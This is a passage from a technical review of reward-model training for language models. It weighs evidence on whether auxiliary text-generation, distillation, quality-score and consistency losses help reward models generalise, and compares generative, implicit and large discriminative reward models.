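Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, kept the LM head and trained it with DPO on the same pairs as the reward head:

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.2 × DPO loss

One version of GRM combines the same two losses as HAF-RM, but gives DPO a weight of only 0.01. Both losses start at about 0.69, so DPO makes up a sixth of HAF-RM's initial loss and a hundredth of GRM's.

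Liu, Shen and colleagues claim that the DPO loss prevents "the inner representation from degrading". They assume that an ideal set of hidden states would suit both an ideal reward head and an ideal LM head. They first show that joint training produces a better policy than fitting the best possible LM head to a backbone trained only on rewards. This follows almost directly from the setup, because only joint training optimises the backbone for the policy. The same step relies on reward-only training having a reward error no higher than that of joint training, so it gives no reason to expect joint training to improve ranking.

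They then convert the policy's error into a distance between hidden states. Let D_joint and D_reward be the average distances from the ideal hidden states after joint and reward-only training. Their bound can be rearranged as

D_joint < (g_max / g_min) × D_reward + 2δ − ε/(αk)

Here g_max and g_min limit how much the ideal LM head's output changes when the hidden states change, δ bounds a small error in the trained LM head, ε is the benefit of optimising both losses together, α is the DPO weight, and k is a constant. If g_max is twice g_min, the bound allows the jointly trained hidden states to be almost twice as far from the ideal as the others, unless the last term is large. Liu, Shen and colleagues say that tuning α can make the bound favourable, but they do not show how large ε is.

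The experiments provide better evidence. The researchers trained separate models on five preference datasets, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, safety and general chat, and tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Backbone | Ordinary loss | DPO alone | HAF-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 69.5 | 68.6 | 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B base | 67.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
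| Mistral 7B Instruct | 73.2 | 75.9 | 76.5 |

HAF-RM beat the ordinary loss with every backbone. With the two Mistral models, however, its learning rate was three times as high as the ordinary loss's. The Phi-2 comparison is cleaner because both losses used the same learning rate, and it still shows a gain of 4.6 points.

DPO alone beat the ordinary loss with both Mistral models, so part of HAF-RM's gain may come from training on the preferences in a second way. On the safety dataset, for example, Mistral Instruct scored 80.8% with the ordinary loss, 92.7% with DPO and 88.7% with HAF-RM. That dataset accounts for almost half of HAF-RM's average gain with this backbone. The model seems to have learned a distinction from the DPO loss that it did not learn from the reward loss, and the reward head then used some of it through the shared hidden states.

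The effect on training speed is also evidence against preservation as the main explanation. Even with a weight of 0.1, the DPO loss let the model reach the same training loss in a fraction of the time. It also made the model overfit sooner, so the researchers had to stop training early. A loss that mainly held the backbone near its pretrained state would be more likely to slow both learning and overfitting.

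The gains on unfamiliar data were uneven. When Liu, Shen and colleagues tested each model on the other datasets of the same broad type, HAF-RM's average advantage was 1.6 points with Phi-2, 0.9 with Mistral base and 2.3 with Mistral Instruct. On related parts of RewardBench, it was 1.7 points with Phi-2, 6.8 with Mistral base and 7.8 with Mistral Instruct. The paper gives 8.35 for Phi-2 on RewardBench, which is the sum of the five differences rather than their mean.

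The large RewardBench gain with Mistral Instruct comes mostly from the smallest training set (8,722 pairs), on which the ordinary reward model scored about 59% and HAF-RM scored 92%. The average gain across the other four training sets was only 1.6 points. HAF-RM may have corrected a training run that had gone badly, which is useful in practice but does not show a general improvement on unfamiliar text.

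### RM-Distiller: text from a stronger teacher

RM-Distiller, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed, trains a small reward model, the student, with help from a larger language model, the teacher. The student keeps its LM head and learns to predict the teacher's own answer to each prompt. For a teacher answer of L tokens, the added loss is

regulariser = (1/L) × Σ [ −α log P_S(y_t) + β Σ_v P_T(v) log (P_T(v) / P_S(v)) ]

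The outer sum runs over the tokens y_t of the answer, and the inner sum over every token v in the vocabulary. P_S and P_T are the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities, given the prompt and the answer so far. The α term is the ordinary likelihood loss, and the β term is the KL divergence between teacher and student.

The likelihood loss and the KL divergence train the student towards different targets. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher's answer contains the first token. The likelihood loss is 0.69 and reaches zero only when the student gives that token a probability of 1. The KL divergence is 0.085 and reaches zero when the student matches all three of the teacher's probabilities, so it also conveys how plausible the other tokens are. Calculating the KL divergence requires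 the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary. OpenAI does not provide the full probabilities for GPT-4o, so the researchers set β to zero for that teacher.

The reward head does not use the Bradley-Terry loss. The teacher scores both answers from 1 to 10, and the student learns to reproduce the difference:

total loss = (1 − α − β) × (reward gap − teacher's score gap)² + regulariser

If the teacher's scores are 8 and 5, the squared error is lowest at a reward gap of 3, so the gap would not grow without limit even without the regulariser. Preventing unlimited growth therefore cannot explain the regulariser's benefit here, though it could still explain the benefit in GRM.

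Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts and added the parts of the method one at a time. "Edited answers" in the table are rejected answers that the teacher improved with as few changes as possible, so the two answers in a pair differ mainly in quality.

| Training | RewardBench, GPT-4o | RM-Bench, GPT-4o | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
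| Bradley-Terry loss | 70.3 | 55.9 | 71.8 | 56.7 |
| Teacher's score gaps | 72.7 | 57.3 | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| Plus edited answers | 76.8 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 61.5 |
| Plus regulariser | 79.5 | 61.1 | 80.2 | 62.7 |

On RewardBench, the regulariser contributed 2.7 of the 9.2 points gained with GPT-4o as the teacher, and 1.5 of the 8.4 points gained with Qwen3-14B. Most of the improvement came from better preference data and score gaps. The complete method also beat the Bradley-Terry loss with much smaller training sets and on benchmarks for bias and instruction-following, but those tests did not measure the regulariser's effect separately.

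The two teachers improved different skills. With GPT-4o, the regulariser raised accuracy on difficult chat from 43.6% to 51.1%, while reasoning accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.4%. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy on difficult chat barely changed and reasoning accuracy rose from 85.4% to 89.0%. Both teachers were used with the same student, so one would expect more similar gains if the regulariser mainly restored language ability that reward training had damaged. The difference may reflect what each teacher's answers taught the student, though the pairs also differed and some of it could be noise.

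The weight of the regulariser mattered as well. These are the results with GPT-4o as the teacher:

| Weight α | RewardBench | RM-Bench, average | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 79.8 | 34.6 |
| 0.1 | 78.2 | 60.5 | 80.6 | 37.7 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 61.1 | 86.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.3 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 87.1 | 27.7 |

At a weight of 0.3, the RewardBench score was lower than with no regulariser. Of the four values, Zhou and colleagues chose 0.2, which scored best on the same benchmarks they used for their main results. Reusing the benchmarks probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat.

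At that weight, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, was 2.4 points lower than without the regulariser. The average rose because accuracy on easy pairs increased by 6.6 points. Learning to write like GPT-4o may have strengthened the student's preference for elaborate answers. With Qwen3-14B, by contrast, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 34.6% on hard pairs and fell slightly on easy ones. All the scores on hard pairs are well below the 50% expected from guessing.

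The Qwen3-14B experiments also separate the likelihood term from the KL term. With the likelihood term alone, the student scored 78.9% on RewardBench and 60.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 78.7% and 61.5% without any regulariser. So a plain text-generation loss, the kind used in GRM's SFT version, barely helped on RewardBench and slightly lowered the RM-Bench score. Adding the KL term, which conveys the most about the teacher, with a weight of 0.2 raised the scores to 80.2% and 62.7%.

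Zhou and colleagues call the teacher a "linguistic anchor", but an anchor meant to preserve the student's abilities would keep it near its own starting point. Their teachers are much better judges than the student was before training. When prompted to act as a judge, the untrained student scored 57.3% on RewardBench, while GPT-4o scored 82.4% and Qwen3-14B 83.9%. The text loss can pass on some of the teacher's knowledge. In one of their examples, the prompt asks how to get the last element of a list in Python. The rejected answer uses the index 0 and the edited answer uses −1. The teacher's answer explains that −1 refers to the last item, so learning to predict it teaches the student the fact it needs to choose between the other two.

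### Scores for separate qualities

If additional knowledge is what helps, an auxiliary loss should work without any text generation. Zhang and colleagues tested such a loss in SMORM, a reward model that removes the LM head and puts two linear heads on the backbone. One gives the usual reward and learns from preference pairs. The other predicts separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity:

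total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + squared error of the predicted quality scores

The second head can be ignored after training, so any improvement in the first head's ranking has to come through the shared hidden states, as in GRM.

With Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, the quality scores raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0% on RewardBench, from 70.3% to 77.4% on HHH-Alignment, and from 68.8% to 72.9% in-distribution. Yang and colleagues' GRM with the SFT loss scored 78.7% on HHH-Alignment and 71.5% in-distribution with the same amount of preference data. With 400,000 pairs, the SMORM reward head reached 83.2% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 79.8% for GRM. A loss with no language modelling can therefore produce gains about as large as those from the SFT loss.

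The difference between SMORM and GRM depends on which GRM results one uses. Zhang and colleagues present SMORM as consistently better. For Mistral 7B Instruct with 40,000 pairs, they report 77.8% on RewardBench for SMORM and at most 76.4% for GRM, but Yang and colleagues report 78.4% for GRM in their own table.

SMORM also had more information to learn from. In the 40,000-pair experiments, the second head used HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 20,000 answers that people had scored for each quality. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took both the preference pairs and the quality scores from one dataset, UltraFeedback. The average RewardBench score still rose from 52.9% to 56.4%, so more detailed labels may help even without a second source of text, although both models performed poorly.

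Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. When two independent sets of data depend on the same parameter, their information adds up. If the preference pairs supply 4 units of information about a parameter, its standard error is 1/√4, or 0.5. If the quality scores add another 12 units, the standard error falls to 1/√16, or 0.25. This reduction in the backbone's random error then reduces the error in the reward.

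This argument depends on one setting of the backbone being right for both tasks and on having enough data for the large-sample approximation to hold, not on preserving pretrained features. If text prediction met the same conditions, the argument would also support GRM, though Zhang and colleagues regard text prediction as conflicting with ranking.

### Consistency between neighbouring tokens

An ordinary reward model learns only from the score at the last token. In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained the scores of unfinished answers, using a method called ICRM. They reasoned that if a language model was almost certain to write a particular next word, adding that word should hardly change the estimate of how good the answer will be.

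Let a and b be two beginnings of the same preferred answer, with b one token longer, and let p be the probability that a separate language model gives to the extra token. The loss for this pair of beginnings is

−p × [ q_b log q_a + q_a log q_b ]

Here q is a score between 0 and 1, computed by subtracting the average score along the rejected answer and applying the sigmoid function. Training treats the factors p, q_b and q_a in front of the logarithms as constants. If p = 0.9, q_a = 0.6 and q_b = 0.8, the coefficient on log q_a is 0.72 and the coefficient on log q_b is 0.54, so the loss puts more weight on raising the lower score. If p were 0.1, the coefficients would be 0.08 and 0.06. For rejected answers, 1 − q replaces q, which pushes the scores down.

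Zhou, Wang and colleagues added this loss to GRM and kept GRM's SFT loss, so their main results show what the consistency loss adds to a text-generation loss. With Gemma 2B, RewardBench accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.8% with 40,000 training pairs and from 73.2% to 75.7% with 400,000. The gain was only 0.2 points with 10,000 pairs, and 0.5 points for a Llama 3 8B model trained on a larger mixture of data. In their table for Gemma 2B with 400,000 pairs, only the comparison with GRM is reliable, because several other baselines match the figures that Yang and colleagues published for Mistral with 40,000 pairs.

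Their ablation suggests that much of the gain came from how the method spreads the preference label over the tokens of an answer, and that language-model probabilities were not the main source. Without the factor p, accuracy with 40,000 pairs was still 75.2%, so the probabilities contributed only 0.6 of the 2.8 points. Accuracy fell to 73.5% without the factors based on the neighbouring score.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained one variant that comes close to testing a reward model without a text-generation loss on the backbone. To avoid running a separate language model, they added a generation head to the reward model's backbone and trained the head to predict text, but blocked the gradients of that text loss from reaching the backbone. This variant scored 74.7% on RewardBench with 40,000 pairs, 1.7 points above GRM. They list the reward loss, the consistency loss and the blocked text loss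 in its total loss, but do not mention GRM's SFT loss. If they trained without it, the consistency loss alone did at least as well as GRM's text-generation loss.

The blocked head's loss on held-out text could also have measured language ability directly during reward training, but Zhou, Wang and colleagues report only the variant's RewardBench accuracy.

### Sizes of gain and the missing control

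The table compares RewardBench averages for different kinds of auxiliary loss, using each method's reported baseline. For GRM, it shows the linear-head version with the SFT loss.

| Auxiliary loss | Backbone | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers as text (GRM) | Gemma 2B | 64.5 | 69.5 | 5.0 |
| Quality scores (SMORM) | Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Consistency, on top of GRM (ICRM) | Gemma 2B | 73.0 | 75.8 | 2.8 |
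| GPT-4o's answers as text (RM-Distiller) | Qwen2.5 3B | 76.8 | 79.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-14B's answers and probabilities (RM-Distiller) | Qwen2.5 3B | 78.7 | 80.2 | 1.5 |

These gains cannot be used to rank the methods, because the starting points and training data differ. With 40,000 pairs, GRM scored 69.5% in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 73.0% in the reproduction by Zhou, Wang and colleagues. This 3.5-point difference between two versions of the same method is larger than three of the five gains in the table. The comparison does show that an improvement of this size is possible without language modelling.

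Language modelling could still help by preserving useful features, while quality scores help by supplying new information. Separating these effects would require a text loss that preserves the backbone's predictions without adding new information. RM-Distiller's KL term would do this if a frozen copy of the student, taken before reward training, replaced the teacher. The KL divergence would then start at zero and rise only when reward training changed the student's next-token probabilities.

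The same experiment should include a penalty on the distance between the current hidden states and the original ones, computed without the LM head. If the KL term improved the ranking of unfamiliar answers and the distance penalty did not, that would be good evidence that preserving language ability matters. If both helped equally, limiting how much the backbone changes would be enough to explain the benefit. If neither helped while the teacher's answers and the quality scores still did, the benefit would more likely come from the extra information they provide. The published experiments on GRM, HAF-RM, RM-Distiller, SMORM and ICRM do not include this comparison.

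## Comparisons with other kinds of reward model

If preference-only training harms reward models by eroding their language ability, models that keep producing text should judge unfamiliar answers better than models trained only to rank, even large ones. Researchers have built strong reward models of both kinds, so there is some evidence on this. It is weaker than the evidence on auxiliary losses, because different kinds of model usually also differ in training data, input or amount of computation.

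### Generative judges

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained discriminative and generative reward models on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, starting from Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The generative model reads an instruction, the prompt and both answers, and learns to produce the token "A" or "B" for the better answer. Their improved generative model, also called GRAM, adds a training stage and label smoothing.

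The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for the 8B backbone and the second for the 3B one.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 69.3 / 68.3 | 74.1 / 72.8 | 76.0 / 76.1 |
| Discriminative, frozen backbone | 66.6 / 63.0 | 74.9 / 70.5 | 77.5 / 67.5 |
| Discriminative with SFT loss | 72.7 / 65.6 | 77.4 / 71.2 | 79.7 / 72.4 |
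| Generative | 66.8 / 65.3 | 80.0 / 78.8 | 80.3 / 77.2 |
| Generative, label smoothing | 67.9 / 66.2 | 80.7 / 79.0 | 79.5 / 78.1 |
| GRAM | 70.4 / 70.6 | 85.1 / 83.6 | 85.4 / 81.9 |

On familiar pairs, the plain discriminative model beat the plain generative one by 2.5 points at 8B and 3.0 at 3B. On RewardBench, the generative model led by about six points at both sizes. It also led on HHH-Alignment, by 4.3 points at 8B and 1.1 at 3B, though the 1.1-point lead means little on a test with so few comparisons.

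The language-ability argument predicts this pattern, but the frozen backbone's results complicate it, because a frozen backbone can't lose language ability. At 8B it did slightly better than the tuned backbone on both unfamiliar tests, as the feature-distortion theory predicts, but was still five points behind the generative model on RewardBench. At 3B it did worse than the tuned backbone and was eight points behind the generative model. An intact backbone is evidently not enough to match a generative judge, although freezing also stops the backbone from learning from the preferences.

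The SFT loss in the third row is GRM's regulariser, so the table also provides an independent test of that method. At 8B it raised accuracy on all three tests, by 3.3 to 3.7 points. At 3B it lowered accuracy on all three, by 1.6 to 3.7 points. Wang, Gan and colleagues conclude that its effectiveness depends on the model. GRM is sensitive to the weight of the text loss, so the difference might also have arisen because the chosen weight suited only the larger model. At 8B the regulariser helped as much on familiar pairs as on unfamiliar ones, whereas a method that protects features needed only outside the training data would be expected to help more on unfamiliar pairs.

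### What a one-token verdict trains

The generative model in this comparison produces very little text. Let u_A and u_B be the LM head's rows of weights for "A" and "B", and let h be the hidden state after the model has read both answers. The difference between the two logits is

Δ = (u_A − u_B) · h

If only the tokens "A" and "B" count, the probability of "A" is σ(Δ), and training the model to produce "A" minimises −log σ(Δ). This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with u_A − u_B in place of the reward vector. The loss still has no term for predicting the words of the prompt or the answers.

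The plain generative model's lead on RewardBench is weak evidence that a reward model needs a text-generation loss, because that model was trained with almost no such loss. Two other differences could explain the lead. The vector u_A − u_B comes from pretraining, whereas a reward head starts out random, so the generative model may suffer less feature distortion for the same reason that head-first training does. The generative model also processes the two answers together and can compare them point by point, while a discriminative model scores each one separately. Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the longer, more varied inputs make the generative task harder to overfit.

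They reach the same connection between the two kinds of model through label smoothing. With a smoothing factor ε, the loss treats the correct verdict as having a probability of 1 − ε and the wrong one as having a probability of ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

Since −log σ(−Δ) equals −log σ(Δ) + Δ, this simplifies to

loss = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second is a penalty that grows with the gap. With ε = 0.1, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.33 at a gap of 2.2 and rises to 0.51 at a gap of 5.

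On the 3B backbone, smoothing raised GRAM's accuracy modestly, from 68.4% to 70.6% on familiar pairs and from 82.1% to 83.6% on RewardBench. At 8B, the best value of ε was about 0.01 for familiar pairs and 0.1 for RewardBench. These values correspond to ideal gaps of 4.6 and 2.2, so a tighter limit on the gap helped on unfamiliar data. This fits the explanation based on unbounded gaps, though the same limit had hurt Xie and colleagues' discriminative models.

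### Generating text before learning preferences

GRAM's other addition does involve substantial text generation. In its first training stage, the model learns to write both answers, one after the other, without knowing which one the judge preferred:

loss = −log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a)

In this formula, x is the prompt and y_a and y_b are the two answers. The second stage trains the model to give the verdict. Wang, Gan and colleagues used the same 400,000 pairs in both stages but ignored the labels in the first. Leaving out the first stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, and leaving out only the term for the second answer lowered it by 1.9.

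GRAM's first stage trains equally on preferred and rejected answers, and it still helps. This is close to a control that the GRM experiments lacked, a text loss that does not favour good answers. Evidently, a text loss can improve ranking by means other than imitating good answers.

However, preservation is unlikely to be the reason, because the first stage ends before preference training begins and so can't hold the hidden states in place while the second stage changes them. The first stage more likely teaches the backbone something about the answers it will later compare. A small experiment on judging summaries supports this reading. All the models learned from 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, and three of them first learned to generate 100,000 pairs of answers.

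| Text in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General answers, no summaries | 67.4 |
| General answers, some summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Training on text from other kinds of task raised accuracy by 10.9 points, so part of the benefit is quite general. Training on summaries alone added another 7.3 points. If this training stage only refreshed the model's language ability, the choice of text should make less difference.

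### Judges that write before they decide

Some generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Generative Reward Models* (2024), by Dakota Mahan and colleagues, describes an early example. Wang, Gan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes such models more accurate.

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024), Zachary Ankner and colleagues trained a reward model to write a critique of an answer before scoring it. An ordinary reward head computes the score from the hidden state at the end of the critique, and training combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a language-modelling loss on critiques. Accuracy on RewardBench was higher than that of ordinary reward models by 4.65 points with an 8B backbone and by 5.84 points with a 70B one.

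The training loss closely resembles GRM's, but the gain has more possible sources. The language-modelling loss may protect the backbone, the critiques in the training data supply extra information, and writing a critique gives the model more computation before it scores the answer. One could separate the first two from the third by training the model the same way and having it score answers without writing critiques. If most of the gain remained, better hidden states would be the likely reason.

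Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) extended GRAM to written reasoning in *GRAM-R²*. They first used 40,500 comparisons with human-written feedback to train a 14B model to explain why a given preference was correct. This model wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs, from which the reward model learned to produce an explanation followed by a verdict. In each of three rounds of self-training, the reward model then judged a further 500,000 unlabelled pairs, the 14B model explained the judgements, and training continued on the results after some filtering. A last round of training used the human-written feedback again.

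The researchers also trained plain discriminative and generative models on the same million labelled pairs. These are the results with an 8B Llama backbone. JudgeBench is a benchmark of difficult questions with objectively correct answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| Generative | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| GRAM-R², majority vote of 16 | 86.1 | 81.6 |

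The plain generative model again beat the discriminative one, by 3.2 and 2.5 points. GRAM-R² gained far more, but it also had a larger teacher, human explanations and 1.5 million extra pairs, and it could reason before answering. Its gains over the plain generative model were largest where reasoning helps most. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 83.7% on the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, but only from 74.8% to 76.0% on the chat questions in RM-Bench. Reasoning at test time could produce this pattern even if both backbones had kept their language ability equally well. Sampling 16 verdicts instead of one added less than a point, so repeated sampling explains little of the gain.

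Training data can also matter more than the difference between the two kinds of model. In the same tests, a version of the original GRAM with a 14B backbone scored 69.9% on RM-Bench and 71.4% on JudgeBench. The plain discriminative model in the table scored higher on both, with a smaller backbone and training on a different, more varied set of labels.

### Implicit reward models

An implicit reward model keeps its LM head and uses it for every score. After DPO training, the reward for an answer is

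r(x, y) = β × [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the trained language model and π_ref is the model as it was before. If reading scores from a working LM head were enough for good generalisation, these models should do well.

The rewards implied by DPO often do worse than reward heads, as Yong Lin and colleagues documented in a 2024 study of how well these rewards generalise. In the HAF-RM experiments, DPO alone beat the ordinary reward loss on familiar pairs with both Mistral backbones, but its accuracy on unseen data was close to 50%, no better than guessing.

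Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. This undercuts a popular explanation of the gap, which is that the implicit model has the harder job because it must learn to do both. The model can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin of δ without making correct answers more than e^(δ/β) times as likely as they were before training. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. If the chance of writing a correct answer started at one in a trillion, it could stay below one in 45 million while the model ranked answers perfectly. This is why their implicit model could check Hamiltonian cycles that it was unable to write.

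Their explanation is that implicit models learn about particular tokens, while reward heads learn about hidden states. In the simplest case, the backbone is frozen and each answer is a single token. Suppose a training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". The DPO update changes only the LM head's rows for "Yes" and "No". The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so the model still has no preference between them, however long it trains. A reward head would also raise the score of "Sure" if the hidden state for "Sure" resembled the one for "Yes".

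With longer answers, an implicit model can learn the opposite of what its training data implies. Probabilities must add up to one, so making one word more likely at a given position in an answer makes its synonyms less likely there. In the experiment on agreeing and disagreeing with statements, where reward heads ranked paraphrased answers perfectly, implicit models ranked only about 2% of them correctly.

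Razin and colleagues then compared the two types on ordinary data, using six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on general chat (UltraFeedback) and the other on maths problems (RewardMATH).

| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
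| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Maths, same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths, different source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Reward heads did better than implicit reward models when the topic stayed the same and the wording changed. Among models trained on chat, however, the implicit ones scored almost ten points higher on maths and code. Feature distortion should harm a reward head most on data this far from its training data, and this is the only result in the table that favours the language-ability argument. The advantage didn't recur among models trained on maths, where both types were close to guessing on chat and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain why the implicit models did better on new topics.

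They ruled out two other explanations for the poorer results of implicit models. The gap remained when they trained reward heads on the hidden states at every token, as implicit models effectively do, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. They also tested a generative reward model, which scores an answer by the probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether the answer is good. Although this model uses the LM head, their main conclusions about reward heads also held for it. The weakness therefore seems to come from adding up the probabilities of the answer's own words rather than from using the LM head.

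Implicit models are an imperfect test of the claim about language ability, because keeping the LM head does not ensure that its predictions stay accurate. DPO rewards differences in probability and can distort what the model writes, as likelihood displacement shows. The poor generalisation of implicit models does refute the simpler idea that a reward model generalises well as long as its scores pass through the LM head.

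### Large discriminative models

The other prediction is that reward models trained only to rank should generalise poorly. POLAR is an extreme test of this. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) further trained pretrained language models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters on up to 3.6 trillion tokens of text, using a ranking loss and no text-generation loss.

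They did not have human preferences on that scale, so they taught the model to recognise which answers came from the same language model. One language model continues a piece of text twice, giving a₁ and a₂, and a different one continues it once, giving b. POLAR reads two continuations at a time and returns a score for how well they match. The loss is

loss = −log σ( r(a₁, a₂) − r(a₁, b) )

which has the Bradley-Terry form. The continuations came from 184 language models and training checkpoints. A second stage used 150,000 prompts with three answers each, ranked by people. POLAR learned to give a higher score to the best answer paired with the second-best than to the best paired with the worst. In use, it therefore needs a good reference answer to compare each new answer with.

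On science and technology questions, POLAR-7B chose the better of two answers 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best of five existing reward models. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Part of this advantage may come from the reference answers given to POLAR-7B. The older models' scores are the better of their results with and without references, but those models had not learned to use them.

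In an ablation, POLAR without its ranking pre-training remained competitive at predicting preferences but worked less well as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues trained an 8B chatbot with several versions of the 7B reward model and averaged the chatbot's scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model used in training | Chatbot's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Ordinary, same human rankings | 59.7 |
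| With reference answers | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and ranking pre-training | 63.2 |

Pre-training the reward model with a ranking loss raised the chatbot's score by 2.4 points with the 7B reward model and by 3.2 with the 1.8B one. If a ranking loss steadily destroyed the abilities a reward model needs, training on trillions of tokens with it should have made the reward model worse.

However, POLAR's task is much broader than ordinary preference training. To tell 184 language models apart, the backbone has to detect differences in vocabulary, style, knowledge and typical mistakes. The trouble with ordinary reward training may be its narrow preference data, in which case a text-generation loss and a broader ranking task are both remedies. It is also possible that POLAR's backbone became much worse at predicting text but still became better at judging responses. Dou and colleagues report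 its ranking loss and its usefulness in reinforcement learning, neither of which depends on next-token prediction.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary reward modelling. The team trained eight models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. They changed the data instead, selecting 26 million preference pairs from 40 million public ones with the help of human annotators, language-model judges and earlier reward models.

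The main 8B model averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, and 70.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style, the 8B model scored 86.5%, while most of the older reward models in the comparison scored between 42% and 57%.

The Skywork model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, while GRAM-R², which has the same 8B Llama backbone, scored 85.7% and 81.0%. A purely discriminative model can evidently compete with a generative judge that reasons in writing. Strong generative judges still do better on problems that need long reasoning. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort scored 89.8% on the reasoning questions and 100% on the coding questions, compared with 75.5% and 78.6% for the Skywork model. The Skywork model did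 better on the knowledge questions, by 76.6% to 67.5%, so a serious loss of what its backbone had learned in pretraining seems unlikely.

The number of pairs mattered less than their quality. In experiments with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier 70B model. Labels from language models alone raised a reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, whereas labels from people who could use search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2. Wrong or ambiguous preferences would explain this better than eroded language ability, since both kinds of data train the backbone with the same loss.

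In one sense, data on this scale make GRM's regulariser unnecessary, because a reward model can clearly do well on these benchmarks without it. A public GRM model built on Llama 3 8B averaged 69.1%, the same as an older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B without the regulariser. Better data raised the Skywork average by 16.7 points, far more than the 2.3 points Yang and colleagues gained on RewardBench with their largest model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that none of the Gemma-2-27B reward models with modified losses beat the original on average, though they caution against generalising from one series of models.

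But nobody in this comparison trained on the 26 million pairs both with and without a text-generation loss, so the regulariser might still help. Training on pairs from more than 40 sources also leaves fewer kinds of prompt unfamiliar to the model, so a high benchmark score may mean that it rarely has to generalise far. A developer with only a few thousand pairs in a specialised field doesn't have that coverage, and GRM's gains were often largest with little data.

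### Values inherited from the backbone

A regulariser that keeps a reward model close to its backbone may also preserve features that developers would rather remove. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such features in ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

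In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The new study used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama models tended to favour agency and the Gemma models communion. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

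The underlying language models had the same leanings in their next-token probabilities, even before they had learned to follow instructions. To compare them, Christian and colleagues gave each token the score

½ (p + q) × log(q/p)

where p is its probability under a Gemma model and q its probability under a Llama model. The first factor stops tokens that neither model would ever write from dominating the comparison. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the difference tended to grow with model size.

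They then trained their own reward models on a 3B Llama and a 2B Gemma backbone, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and identical settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took around 100,000 pairs or more. Training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between a Qwen-based model and either of the others.

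These results bear on the claim that preference training erodes the language model. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences still ranks words partly by how likely its backbone was to write them, so a good deal of what the backbone learned must survive. The experiments used LoRA, which limits how much training can change the backbone, but the ten public models showed the same pattern.

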